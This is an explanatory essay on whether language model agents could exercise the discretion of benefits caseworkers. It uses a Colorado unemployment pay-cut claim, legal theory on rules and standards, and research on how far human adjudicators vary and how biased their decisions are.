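# Can language model agents exercise the discretion that caseworkers are trusted with?

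## What discretion do caseworkers have, and what would a language model have to do to exercise it?

Caseworkers handle individual claims for public benefits or services, such as unemployment insurance, food assistance, disability payments or public housing. Some, usually called adjudicators or eligibility workers, have legal power to grant or refuse a claim. Others work for nonprofits and can only advise. Much of an adjudicator's work is arithmetic and checking forms, but benefits law also contains terms such as "good cause" and "unreasonable", and the adjudicator has to decide what they mean in a particular person's situation. Discretion is the room the law leaves an official to make such choices, within limits and for reasons that others can review.

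Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a claim file and write a reasoned decision on it. Whether they could do the adjudicator's job depends on what the job involves, which is easiest to see by following one claim.

### One claim, from filing to appeal

Unemployment insurance pays a temporary income to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Each US state runs its own scheme under federal law. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied Colorado's scheme in *Learning When Not to Decide*, with access to the guide that the state's labour department gives its adjudicators. In one simple case from the paper, an employer cuts a worker's hourly pay from $35 to $25. The employer says the cut is permanent and blames budget constraints. The worker quits within a week of the cut taking effect. The going rate for the job in that area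 is $32 to $38 an hour. Can the worker collect benefits?

The worker first files a claim, reporting their wages and explaining why the job ended. One condition at this stage is a rule, meaning a legal test that the law fixes in advance. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment (CDLE) requires at least $2,500 in gross wages over the past 18 months, and checking that against a payroll database requires no judgement.

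The employer then hears of the claim and can dispute it. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), who shadowed Colorado adjudicators for *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, report that the adjudicator has to do fact-finding if the two accounts disagree. This means sending questions to the worker, the employer or both and waiting for answers, sometimes for weeks. The adjudicator chooses which leads to follow and how to word the questions (many adapt old questions that they keep in a spreadsheet). The adjudicator also has to notice when something a claimant mentions in passing, such as staffing and safety, could be a legal ground for quitting. In the paper's trial with eight adjudicators and 200 past claims, the adjudicators wanted more facts in 87% of claims. All the claims came from workers who had quit, so the figure for unemployment claims in general is probably lower; an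 undisputed layoff may need no questions.

Under the *Deputy's decision* section of the Colorado Revised Statutes, the adjudicator, whom the statute calls a deputy, must then issue a decision with findings of fact, conclusions of law and an order. Either side can appeal to a hearing officer, and under the Code of Colorado Regulations any written statement of disagreement counts as an appeal. According to a Colorado practice guide's *Overview Of The Hearing Process*, the hearing starts afresh, with evidence on any relevant issue. The loser then has 20 calendar days to appeal to the Industrial Claim Appeals Office, which can affirm, modify, reverse or set aside the result under the statutes' *Industrial claim appeals office review* section. The next appeal is to a court, whose review is much narrower. According to the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Appeals Quick Guide*, the court hears no new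 evidence and looks only for errors of law, clearly wrong findings of fact or abuse of discretion.

So the adjudicator's decision is provisional on paper. For a claimant who never appeals, it is the only decision there is.

### What the pay-cut file contains

Colorado law allows full benefits to a worker who leaves a job over an "unreasonable" reduction in pay. "Unreasonable" is a standard, a legal test whose content is worked out by the person applying it. Below is the file next to the questions that arise under the statute and the guide.

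| What the adjudicator has to settle | Kind of test | What the file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Did the worker earn $2,500 in 18 months? | Rule | Nothing, but wage records would answer it |
| Did the worker lose only overtime or a shift bonus? | Rule, with an exception where the employer guaranteed that pay | The employer cut the hourly rate, so the rule doesn't apply |
| Did the worker object and refuse the new terms? | Condition in the guide | The worker quit within a week; no mention of an objection |
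| Was the cut unreasonable? | Standard | The size of the cut, the local rate, and whatever bears on the four factors below |
| Did it hit this worker alone, or everyone in similar jobs? | Factor within the standard | Nothing |
| What were economic conditions like in the state? | Factor within the standard | Nothing |
| What state were the employer's finances in? | Factor within the standard | "Budget constraints", with no figures |
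| Did others in similar jobs agree to the cut? | Factor within the standard | Nothing |

The cut comes to 29%, and the new rate is $7 below the bottom of the local range. The law requires the adjudicator to consider four factors in deciding whether that is unreasonable, and the file has nothing on three of them and very little on the fourth. Many people would call the cut unreasonable from the figures alone, but the answer might change if the employer was close to bankruptcy and the whole workforce took the same cut.

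Local pay isn't among the listed factors for pay cuts, but it can still count because the list is open. In *Albaitis v. Industrial Commission*, a 1980 case on an earlier version of the statute, the Colorado Court of Appeals held that the agency must consider other pertinent factors as well as the listed reasons, since a closed list would deny benefits to people whose situations didn't fit it precisely. Appeal decisions also add to the standard case by case. In *Rulon v. Industrial Commission* (1986), the same court found a pay cut unreasonable because the employer had never told the worker that her performance was unsatisfactory, which left her no chance to correct it and keep the higher rate. That ruling doesn't decide the $25 case, where the employer blames the budget, but it does suggest asking whether the budget was the real reason.

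The condition about objecting is mostly easier. The Industrial Claim Appeals Office's *Law Library* (2019), a digest of Colorado cases, includes two rulings on changed working conditions which show that the outcome can depend heavily on what the worker did afterwards. One claimant worked for seven more months under a heavier load and accepted a raise, and the court held that she had acquiesced. Another stayed six months after losing his position but had not acquiesced, because he filed a grievance and a lawsuit during that time. Leaving within a week suggests that the worker did not accept the change, but the guide's question is whether the worker objected, and the file contains no record of an objection.

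### Discretion that the law gives and discretion that the job gives

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished senses of "discretion" that he thought people confused without noticing. An official has weak discretion when there is a test to apply but applying it takes judgment. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a sergeant ordered to form a team of the most experienced soldiers. The sergeant has to judge which soldiers those are and can be wrong. A sergeant ordered to pick any five soldiers has strong discretion, because there is no test to apply. Dworkin also described a second weak sense, in which an official has discretion if no one can overrule the decision, as with an umpire's call.

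By this scheme the pay-cut adjudicator has weak discretion, because the adjudicator has to apply a test set by statute and people higher up can find that it was applied badly. A caseworker with two emergency grants left, ten qualified applicants and no instructions about whom to prefer would have strong discretion. The difference matters a lot for judging a machine, because its answers can be scored against a legal test, even a vague one. Without a test, nobody can measure accuracy, and the argument has to be about who should choose.

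While Dworkin wrote about what the law permits, the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied what public employees do day to day. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1969) gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public workers who deal constantly with citizens, have considerable independence and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. His first examples were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, who were all short of time and information and faced contradictory expectations. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) extended the account to welfare workers and others, and argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, a legislature may promise benefits to workers who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, but in Colorado the adjudicators' decisions determine who gets them.

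Lipsky also gave several reasons why discretion survives attempts to remove it. Some situations are too complicated for instructions to cover. Others call for a response to the individual. People want public agencies to be impartial but also to show compassion in special circumstances, and reforms alternate between the two. He thought discretion also served workers' self-regard and encouraged clients to believe that the worker could help them. More rules don't necessarily mean less discretion. Welfare regulations, for example, were so long and changed so often that workers could only apply them selectively.

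A language model might well shrink that last source of discretion. Magesh and colleagues put Colorado's labour and employment code at nearly 400,000 words, and software can search all of it for every claim. But searching the code can't determine whether this employer's $10 cut was unreasonable.

### Five tasks under one name

An adjudicator who "exercises discretion" may be doing any of at least five things, and a system could be good at one and very bad at another.

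The simplest kind of discretion to describe is applying a standard to known facts. If the missing facts in the pay-cut file showed that the employer was profitable, cut nobody else's pay and ignored the worker's written objection, the caseworker would only have to decide whether "unreasonable" fits and give reasons that a hearing officer would accept.

Real files have gaps, so the adjudicator also has to judge whether there are enough facts to decide. Afane and colleagues say that if a statute requires a factor and the file lacks it, the right output is no decision yet. That is a sensible default, but the adjudicator still has to judge whether the missing fact could change the outcome. Some might say that, with a 29% cut, nothing about the state's economy could. An agency also can't wait indefinitely for replies. The *Law Library* reports a ruling that Colorado's agency has no duty to look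 for evidence about working conditions at other employers; the parties have to bring it. According to the practice guide, once a claimant has made out a basic case, the employer has to produce evidence against it. An adjudicator therefore needs to know when to ask again and when to decide the case on the burden of proof.

Discretion also includes weighing evidence and credibility. Suppose the worker says, "I told my manager I wouldn't work for $25," and the manager remembers no such conversation. Neither has anything in writing. The system that Afane and colleagues built treats such a conflict as a gap and recommends more fact-finding. That is reasonable, but the two may repeat their accounts, and someone then has to decide whom to believe.

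Another kind of discretion is making exceptions for hardship, which requires knowing where the law allows hardship as a reason and how much of it is enough. If the worker has children and an eviction notice, that is a reason for sympathy, but it has no bearing on whether the pay cut was unreasonable. If the same worker misses an appeal deadline while in hospital, the hardship does count, because Colorado lets the agency accept a late appeal for good cause and consider any relevant circumstances.

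Caseworkers in unemployment insurance don't have to rank people for scarce help, because everyone who qualifies gets paid. In public housing, where an unemployed worker who is short of rent might apply, they do. Lipsky describes a rule the Boston Housing Authority adopted in 1968 to integrate its projects by race and take assignment decisions away from its staff. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and anyone who refused them all went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the rule and wanted to go on favouring elderly white tenants. They stretched the provisions for exceptions, told preferred applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and found some lost files but not others. Managers failed to report vacancies. The law had given these workers very little discretion, but they took it anyway, and their example shows that discretion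 isn't always used kindly.

### What a language model agent is

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce text in response to text. A language model agent is a system in which such a model reads a case file, asks questions, uses tools such as a statute search, and takes steps towards a decision.

Government software that decides claims is much older. Afane and colleagues describe the legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, for which specialists translated statutes by hand, provision by provision, into decision trees. A tree could check the $2,500 rule perfectly, but it could apply the "unreasonable" standard only if someone had defined the word beforehand, say as any cut above 20%, which would have turned the standard into a rule. These systems coped badly with changes in the law and with cases their builders hadn't anticipated, but they had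 the great virtue of stopping when a fact was missing.

A language model needs no such translation. Given the guide and the pay-cut file, it will write a fluent paragraph on why the cut was or wasn't unreasonable. But it may do so even when the file lacks the facts needed to decide, as the late-2025 models that Afane and colleagues tested usually did. Their remedy, SPEC, splits the work among three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The first only draws up a checklist of requirements from the guide. For each requirement, the second either quotes the passage of the file that meets it or marks it as unaddressed. The third reviews that work and can overturn it. If an important gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists the information it needs; otherwise it decides. For the pay-cut file, that list would ideally include whether other workers took the cut and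 whether this one objected.

SPEC doesn't send those questions to anyone. Magesh and colleagues came closer to that step with a model that suggests topics and drafts questions for the worker or employer, which an adjudicator then edits. Neither system takes a claim from filing to a signed order.

### Matching caseworkers, being right, and having the right to decide

"A language model can do this job" might mean that the model's decisions match those of caseworkers. Researchers can check this against past files, and developers can train for it. Magesh and colleagues trained their question-drafting model on claims from adjudicators whom managers had identified as among the most experienced. This is a good way to copy better work, but it is still copying. Their paper describes a "benefits roulette" in which the result may depend more on who gets the file than on what is in it. It also cites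 an estimate that 44% of food assistance denials are incorrect, and a model that matched those denials perfectly would reproduce every error.

A stronger claim is that the model decides correctly. For the $2,500 rule, the correct answer can be found in wage records. For "unreasonable", it must come from the statute, the guide and the decisions of appeal bodies. Even then, a court that intervenes only for abuse of discretion will uphold some decisions it would not have made itself. An accuracy score on a standard therefore partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Such scores still have some value, because some answers are plainly bad, such as denying benefits in the pay-cut case on the ground that overtime doesn't count.

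No accuracy score can establish that a model may legitimately decide cases. Colorado's statute gives the first decision to a deputy, who must give findings and reasons. A model can write these in seconds, but someone must still have the authority to issue them and must take responsibility if they are wrong. Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats", but he offered this as a fact about his time, without arguing for it at length. The formats he discusses, such as a fixed procedure for dispatching ambulances, are also much cruder than a system that can read an employer's letter and ask a follow-up question. An objection to letting such a system decide the pay-cut case would need a reason other than that it can't handle a case that doesn't fit a form.

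## Why do eligibility laws leave some questions to judgement?

Colorado could have defined an unreasonable pay cut as any cut above 20%. An adjudicator would then need only the old and new wages, and a worker could calculate the cut before quitting. The state did choose a number for the earnings test, which requires at least $2,500. Legal theorists explain in several ways why lawmakers write a number into one condition and a word like "unreasonable" into another. Some explanations are about cost and would weaken if a machine could apply vague words cheaply, but others would still hold.

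### What legislators can't foresee

The best-known explanation comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. General words, and the rules that use them, have clear cases and borderline cases that the language doesn't settle. Hart called this "open texture". Even a term that looks exact, such as "gross wages", can leave someone to decide whether it includes tips that the employer never recorded.

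Hart thought that better drafting couldn't fix this. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully decided what they want. People who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet have not yet asked how much quiet they would give up for children with toy cars. When a child brings one, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the law's aim more definite. The pay-cut law has the same gap. Its drafters may have been thinking of an employer who cuts one person's pay to drive them out. If an employer cuts everyone's pay by 29% to avoid closing down, the adjudicator can't decide from the word "unreasonable" alone and has to ask whether the state wants to support workers who refuse that bargain.

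The Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller had objected in 1958 to an earlier version of Hart's argument. He imagined veterans mounting a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the ban applies, so Fuller thought that even the clear cases depend on a law's purpose. If he was right, the margin is wider than Hart supposed, and skill with language isn't enough to apply a statute.

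Legislators sometimes leave a question to judgement because they can't agree on a specific rule. A majority may vote for the word "unreasonable" when there is no majority for a threshold of 10%, 20% or 30%. The adjudicator then has to decide what counts as unreasonable.

### What precise rules get wrong

Frederick Schauer, a legal theorist, explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a precise rule can cover both too much and too little for its purpose. Suppose a restaurant owner bans dogs to spare customers annoyance. The ban keeps out a guide dog that would have slept under the table, but does nothing about a customer who shouts into a phone. A 20% threshold for pay cuts would have the same problem. It would pay benefits to a director who quit over a 21% cut that every director had agreed to, and refuse them to a worker who quit because their employer cut their pay by 19% in revenge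 for a safety complaint. Employers who knew the threshold might also cut pay by 19% to stay below it.

Schauer still saw a case for rules. If adjudicators could ignore the 20% line whenever it seemed to serve the law badly, the line would be only a suggestion and nobody could rely on it. A rule therefore has to bind even in some cases where it gives a bad result. Lawmakers may accept those results if they expect adjudicators' own judgement to produce worse ones. So the case for rules gets stronger as trust in the adjudicator falls, whether the adjudicator is a person or a language model.

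Vague standards also produce bad results. Endicott and Yeung, two legal scholars, compare ways of banning drunk driving in *The Death of Law?* (2021). A law against driving when impairment makes it "unduly dangerous" would match its purpose perfectly, but whether a driver had broken it would depend on each police officer's opinion. A blood-alcohol limit is too strict for some people and too lax for others, but an officer with a breathalyser can apply it fairly. It gives drivers less guidance, because they usually can't measure the alcohol in their blood. Endicott and Yeung point out that lawmakers often have to decide whether they most want a law to fit its purpose, guide citizens or restrain officials.

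The constitutional scholar Kathleen Sullivan collected the arguments for rules and for standards in *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992). Defenders of both appeal to fairness. Defenders of rules mean that officials can't favour people they like, while defenders of standards mean that officials needn't treat two people alike when their situations differ in a way that matters. Both also appeal to usefulness, since rules save effort and let people plan, while standards can keep up with changing conditions and are harder to game. Defenders of rules add that rules protect liberty, because people know in advance where the state's power stops, and serve democracy, because the legislature keeps the policy choices. Defenders of standards add that standards help people who can't afford advice on how to stay just inside a line, and force the decision-maker to weigh the considerations openly.

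The strength of that last argument depends on what officials write down. A denial letter that merely repeats the statute doesn't show that the official weighed anything. Complaints about consistency also persist. *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* (Bernstein, 2025) argues that the US Supreme Court's flexible standards often produce inconsistent and unworkable results in the lower courts.

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis, an expert on administrative law, argued that agencies should get rid of the discretion they don't need and confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits, as Colorado does by saying that the loss of overtime generally doesn't count as a pay cut. Structuring it means controlling how officials choose within those limits, as the four factors and the duty to give reasons do. Checking it means having somebody else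 review the decision, which in Colorado happens mainly when one side appeals.

Davis expected legislatures to do little to confine discretion, and he wanted agencies to write rules as they gained experience. He thought a rule could be as small as one hypothetical case and its answer. An agency that isn't ready to define "unreasonable" could still announce that a 29% cut is unreasonable when a profitable employer imposes it on one worker.

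### What it costs to decide in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, both for the people trying to obey them and for the adjudicators. Rules therefore suit questions that come up often, since the cost of writing one is spread over many cases.

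As an invented example, suppose a rule costs $100,000 to write and $5 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $10,000 to write and $50 per case. The rule costs $90,000 more to write but saves $45 per case, so it is cheaper above 90,000 ÷ 45 = 2,000 cases. If a language model cuts the cost of applying the standard to $6, the rule saves only $1 per case, and the threshold rises to 90,000 cases.

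| Number of cases | Rule | Standard applied by a person | Standard applied by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $102,500 | $35,000 | $13,000 |
| 2,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 | $22,000 |
| 20,000 | $200,000 | $1,010,000 | $130,000 |
| 90,000 | $550,000 | $4,510,000 | $550,000 |

The old threshold fits Colorado's law fairly well. Every claimant has to pass the earnings test, so setting the required amount once saves money. Far fewer people quit over a pay cut, and their circumstances vary more. With the model, an agency that cared only about administrative costs would leave many more questions to standards. But the new threshold could easily change, because it depends on a one-dollar difference in cost per case between the standard and the rule. If applying the standard with the model cost $8 per case, the threshold would be 30,000 cases, and at $5 or less the rule would never pay for itself.

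The example leaves out the cost of mistakes. If every wrong decision costs $500 (another invented figure), the model's saving of $44 per case disappears once the model gets about nine more decisions wrong in every hundred than the adjudicator. The rule has error costs too, some of them deliberate. A 20% line that gave the wrong result in one case out of ten would add $50 per case, as much as paying a person to apply the standard. Using $500 for every error is also too simple, because a wrongful denial falls on someone who has just lost their wages.

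Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule can have forty conditions, and an adjudicator can apply a standard crudely. Comparing a bare 20% line with a careful adjudicator therefore makes rules look somewhat less accurate than they can be. A longer rule could cover company-wide cuts, retaliation and employers close to bankruptcy. It would lead to fewer mistakes but take more work to write.

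The example also leaves out the worker's need to know in advance whether the pay cut justifies quitting. The worker whose pay falls to $25 must decide before any adjudicator reviews the case. Quitting may mean losing both the wage and the benefits, but staying can count as accepting the cut. Under a 20% rule, the worker could check in a minute. Montana once had a speed law that required only that drivers be reasonable, and a court struck it down because it gave them too little notice of what was legal, as the law professor John McGinnis recounts in Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*. A worker who misjudges what "unreasonable" means in an unemployment claim isn't punished, but may go without an income.

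### A separate command for every case

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett think technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they predict a new form of law called the micro-directive. The legislature would enact only a goal. Machines would turn it into a huge catalogue of simple commands, and each person would receive the one that fitted their situation when they needed it. In *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (2019), they compare a yield sign to a standard, a stop sign to a clumsy rule, and a smart traffic light to an early micro-directive. The light may take account of traffic, weather and the time of day, but the driver sees only red or green.

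In the pay-cut case, the worker would open an app on the day of the cut and read "you may leave and claim" or "you may not". That answer would be as clear as the 20% line and, if the prediction were good, would fit the case as well as a careful adjudicator's decision. The idea is attractive, and it directly answers Kaplow's problem because the machine does the laborious work of filling in the rule.

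Casey and Niblett acknowledge that technology can't supply a law's goal. An algorithm designed only to minimise car accidents would set the speed limit at zero, so someone has to put exact weights on safety, travel time, pollution and fuel. An algorithm designed only to save the unemployment fund money would never treat a pay cut as unreasonable, and one designed only to protect workers' incomes might approve every claim. Colorado's statute lists four factors but doesn't give their weights. Casey and Niblett accept that older forms of law may survive wherever people can't agree on a purpose, which could include a large part of benefits law.

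They suggest that the machine could get round this by learning to predict what past judges would have decided, without a stated goal. But they warn that this method copies any bias that most judges share, works badly where there are few cases and can't follow a change in the law's purpose. It may also stop producing the new decisions from which the law develops. They ask what the machine should decide if 60% of judges would find a defendant liable. In *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, Weber also criticises perfectly predictable law.

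Other critics object that the person receiving the command can't see the reasons for it. Casey and Niblett reply that the human brain is even more of a black box, and that written opinions may only justify a decision the judge reached on other grounds. They would rather have the state publish the goal, the method, the choice of data and regular audits of the results. This would help a legislator judge whether the system works overall, but it would be much less useful to the worker in the pay-cut case, who has to decide whether to appeal and needs to know whether the system treated the employer's claim about the budget as true.

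There is also the matter of who builds the system. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), describe benefits programs in which programmers wrote the wrong rules into the software, mostly by mistake or inattention. People lost benefits without explanation, and they had trouble challenging the decisions because the systems kept no usable record of the reasons. Nobody had voted for those rules. Casey and Niblett share some of this worry. They warn that a private supplier might favour one side or hide how its product works, and they want the government either to build such systems or to regulate the firms that do. (Niblett co-founded a company that applies machine learning to law, as the paper discloses.)

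Endicott and Yeung think the loss would go deeper than bad suppliers. If a machine's pattern-finding produces the commands, they think, the state will be responsible for ordering people to obey but much less responsible for what the commands contain. They call the result the death of law. They still see no objection in principle to a machine that scores driving tests, but they would never let one judge who is competent to vote. The pay-cut question falls between these cases. Like a driving test, it decides whether a person meets a condition. But a bad driving examiner's mistakes eventually show up in accident figures, and no such figures exist for checking judgements about what is "unreasonable".

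### What language models change

Casey and Niblett had in mind a statistical system that needs a goal and a large amount of data. A language model can apply the word "unreasonable" to a case file without either. Experiments that give models and judges the same cases can test how well it does so.

This helps the argument for micro-directives in one way. A worker could describe the pay cut to a model before quitting and get an answer within seconds, so a standard could provide some of the notice that people used to get only from rules. But Casey and Niblett concede that advance commands work best where the relevant evidence is easy to get, and the worker usually can't see the employer's accounts and may not know whether colleagues will accept the cut. Unless the state promised to honour the answer, it would also be only a forecast, and a hearing officer could disagree two months after the worker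 had quit.

In other ways language models count against the prediction. The statute would still use the word "unreasonable", with its open texture, and the model would still decide what the word meant after the event. The law would therefore still be a standard, but it would cost less to apply to each case. McGinnis argues in an essay for Law & Liberty that computing power favours standards, because better legal search and prediction reduce the uncertainty that was their main disadvantage. He seems closer to the truth on this point than Casey and Niblett, at least for questions like the pay cut.

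Using a language model makes the value choices harder to find. The system that Casey and Niblett described would have required somebody to write down the weights, and a claimant's lawyer could have disputed them. A language model will decide the case of the nearly bankrupt employer without anyone having stated a weight. Its answer depends on the text it learned from, the developer's later training and the agency's instructions. If an agency added one sentence telling the model to be sceptical of people who quit, thousands of claims might come out differently. Agencies have always steered adjudicators through guides and memos, but people can read those, and nobody can inspect a model to see how much weight it gives an employer's finances.

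An agency could also use a language model to do what Davis recommended and write more of the law down in advance. The model could draft 500 imaginary pay cuts that differ in size, motive and the state of the employer's business, with a proposed answer and reasons for each. Officials would correct them and publish the ones they were prepared to defend. Workers could then look up the nearest example before quitting, and adjudicators would have to follow it or explain why the case was different. If this cut the cost of writing the rule in the invented example from $100,000 to $30,000, the threshold would fall from 90,000 cases to 20,000, even with a model applying the standard at $6 a case. The examples still wouldn't cover every case, as Hart would have expected, and adjudicators would have to decide what "unreasonable" means in the rest.

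## How well do human caseworkers use their discretion?

When an agency leaves a decision to its staff, the outcome depends partly on which official gets the case. The size of this effect is hard to measure. If one adjudicator grants 60% of claims and a colleague grants 40%, the first may be more generous or may have had stronger claims that year. Researchers address this by studying agencies that assign cases roughly at random. Each official should then get about the same mix of cases, so a lasting difference in grant rates has to come from the officials.

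US disability insurance comes close to this. It pays people whose medical condition prevents substantial paid work and is expected to last at least a year or end in death. A state examiner makes the first decision, and in most offices software assigns each new file to the next examiner in line. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) uses two years of these decisions. *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* (French and Song, 2012) studies the administrative law judges who hear appeals and take cases in rotation. To check that the rotation worked, French and Song tried to predict the leniency of each applicant's judge from the applicant's age, sex, race, diagnosis, past earnings and other traits. Those traits explained 3.9% of the variation in who won, but only 0.02% of the variation in judges' leniency. *Refugee Roulette*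 (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compares asylum officials in the same office who decided claims from people of the same nationality.

| Officials | Decisions | Number of officials | How much they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability examiners, 2005–2006 | 2.2 million | About 8,700 | Grant rates of 17% at the 1st percentile and 64% at the 99th; standard deviation of 10 points, or 6 after adjusting for the mix of cases |
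| Disability appeal judges, 1990s | 1.8 million | 1,497 | Standard deviation of 6.6 points, compared with cases in the same office on the same day |
| Asylum officers, over seven years | 133,000 | 884 | In one office, grant rates for Chinese applicants from 0% to 68% |
| Immigration judges, over four and a half years | 140,000 | 225 | For Colombian applicants in Miami, 5% before one judge and 88% before another |

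The asylum rows give the ends of the range, which always make the differences look larger than a standard deviation would. But those two judges weren't isolated cases, since half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. Asylum may also leave more room for disagreement than disability claims do. A disability examiner has medical records and, for many cases, a grid that combines age, education and work experience. Asylum officers have to determine who is telling the truth, according to Temple Law School's *Ramji-Nogales Publishes Asylum Adjudication Study*, which describes a later analysis of 383,000 cases. Lawyers had seen similar disparities in other agencies, and *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, Taylor's reply to the asylum study, called it déjà vu.

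### What the spread means for an applicant

Maestas and colleagues estimated that for 23% of disability applicants, the choice of first examiner determined whether they ever got benefits, even after appeals. Another 57% would have got benefits whichever examiner they had, though many only on appeal, and the remaining 20% would never have got them. The first decision, before any appeal, depended on the examiner for 60% of applicants.

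Those percentages compare an examiner who grants everything with one who grants nothing, and hardly any examiner does either. On average, examiners' grant rates are about 8 percentage points from the mean, so sending every applicant to the average examiner in their office would change the final outcome for about 2% of them (0.23 × 0.08). The same arithmetic gives about 5% for first decisions. Still, 2% of this sample is about 40,000 people. Younger applicants, people with low past earnings and people with mental impairments were especially likely to be on the margin.

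The judge who heard an appeal also affected an applicant's chance of getting benefits for years. Three years later, the allowance rate was 9 points below average for applicants whose judge was stricter than 95% of the others, and 8 points above average for those whose judge was more lenient than 95%. But a strict judge often only delayed payment, since over 60% of the people whom a judge refused won benefits within ten years by appealing further or applying again (French and Song, 2014). Most of them stayed out of work in the meantime, because having a job would have undermined their claim.

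### Why the spread doesn't show who is right

Suppose two adjudicators each get 100 pay-cut claims of the same average strength, and one grants 40 while the other grants 60. If 60 claims in each pile deserve benefits, the second adjudicator may be perfect and the first has made at least 20 mistakes. If 40 deserve them, the reverse is true, and if 50 do, both have made at least ten mistakes. The grant rates alone can't show which of these is the case. Equal rates wouldn't show that the adjudicators agree either, because two who each grant 50 claims may disagree about which 50 deserve benefits. When Maestas and colleagues say that a decision depended on the examiner, they mean only that someone else in the office would have decided differently.

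In disability cases, researchers can at least check what happened to applicants after the decision. Maestas and colleagues linked applications to earnings records and found that, without benefits, employment among the marginal group would have been 28 percentage points higher two years later, and the share earning more than the programme's limit for "substantial" work would have been 19 points higher. A strict examiner could argue that this 19% didn't meet the legal test, while a lenient one could reply that most of the marginal group wouldn't have reached the limit even if refused. Neither argument is conclusive, because people who can work may not find a job, and some refused applicants avoid work while they appeal.

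French and Song also found weak evidence in favour of lenient judges. If these judges grant benefits to more people by accepting healthier applicants, the benefits should reduce those applicants' earnings by more. The loss was larger with lenient judges ($4,131 a year, against $3,451 with strict ones), but the difference was modest and not statistically significant. So the people whom only a lenient judge would have accepted were not clearly fitter for work than the others.

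Black, French and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Mortality*, also used the random assignment of judges, and found that getting benefits raised the ten-year death rate of marginal applicants by 2.8 percentage points. For sicker people with clearer cases, benefits seem to have reduced it. The result is a reason to doubt that officials should pay whenever they are unsure. It doesn't make the lenient judges wrong in law, since the legal test is whether a person can work, not whether the money will do them good.

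### Race and other things that shouldn't matter

A stricter standard would at least be fair between applicants if officials applied it to everyone. In French and Song's data, judges allowed 67.3% of claims from white applicants and 58.6% from Black applicants. The gap shrinks to about 5 points after adjustment for age, sex, education, work history, type of diagnosis and whether the applicant had a lawyer. The remaining gap is suspicious but doesn't prove bias, because the adjustment covers the type of diagnosis but not its severity, which can differ a lot between two people with back pain.

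In the asylum study, the chance of winning varied strongly with the quality of the applicant's lawyer, the judge's gender and the judge's previous career. A good lawyer may present a better case, but the effects of the judge's gender and career are harder to explain innocently, because a clerk had assigned the cases at random. The study recommended better training and stronger, more independent review, and advised against quotas for granting asylum.

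*Deciding to Discipline* (Schram, Soss and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment on whether a client's race affects the decisions of case managers in Florida's welfare programme. These workers can recommend a sanction, which is a cut in benefits for breaking the programme's rules, and they have some room to decide when a lapse deserves one. The researchers gave them short invented cases that varied the client's race or ethnicity and whether the case mentioned something discrediting, such as an earlier sanction. The discrediting detail made the case managers more likely to recommend a sanction for Black and Latina clients, but made no clear difference for white clients.

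Invented cases carry no consequences, and people may answer them differently from real ones, so the researchers also analysed the state's records. In those records, the results for Latina clients were mixed, but an earlier sanction again raised the risk of another one more for Black clients than for white ones. A simple comparison of sanction rates by race could easily have missed this pattern, because the case managers held a past lapse against some people and overlooked it in others, rather than being harsher to every Black client. An official could do the same with workers who quit over a pay cut, treating a missed shift as irrelevant for one and as a sign of unreliability for another, and each decision letter would look sensible on its own.

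### How often are refusals wrong?

Auditors can check decisions more directly where the law consists mostly of rules, because a second person can redo the calculation. The best-documented example is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food assistance in the US. Magesh and colleagues' estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect comes from an official measure, the case and procedural error rate. This measure covers decisions to refuse, suspend or end benefits, and it counts faulty procedure as well as wrong outcomes. For example, if a family earns too much to qualify but the agency's notice gives the wrong reason, the refusal can count as an error. The 44% is therefore a fair guide to how often agencies mishandle refusals, but the share of refusals that turned away an eligible family must be lower, perhaps much lower.

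The rate also varies widely between states. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* table for fiscal year 2024 puts it at 18.4% in Idaho, 42.8% in Colorado and 82.3% in Georgia. Georgia's caseworkers are unlikely to misjudge who is poor four times as often as Idaho's. Some of the difference may come from paperwork, since one badly worded standard letter can make thousands of refusals defective.

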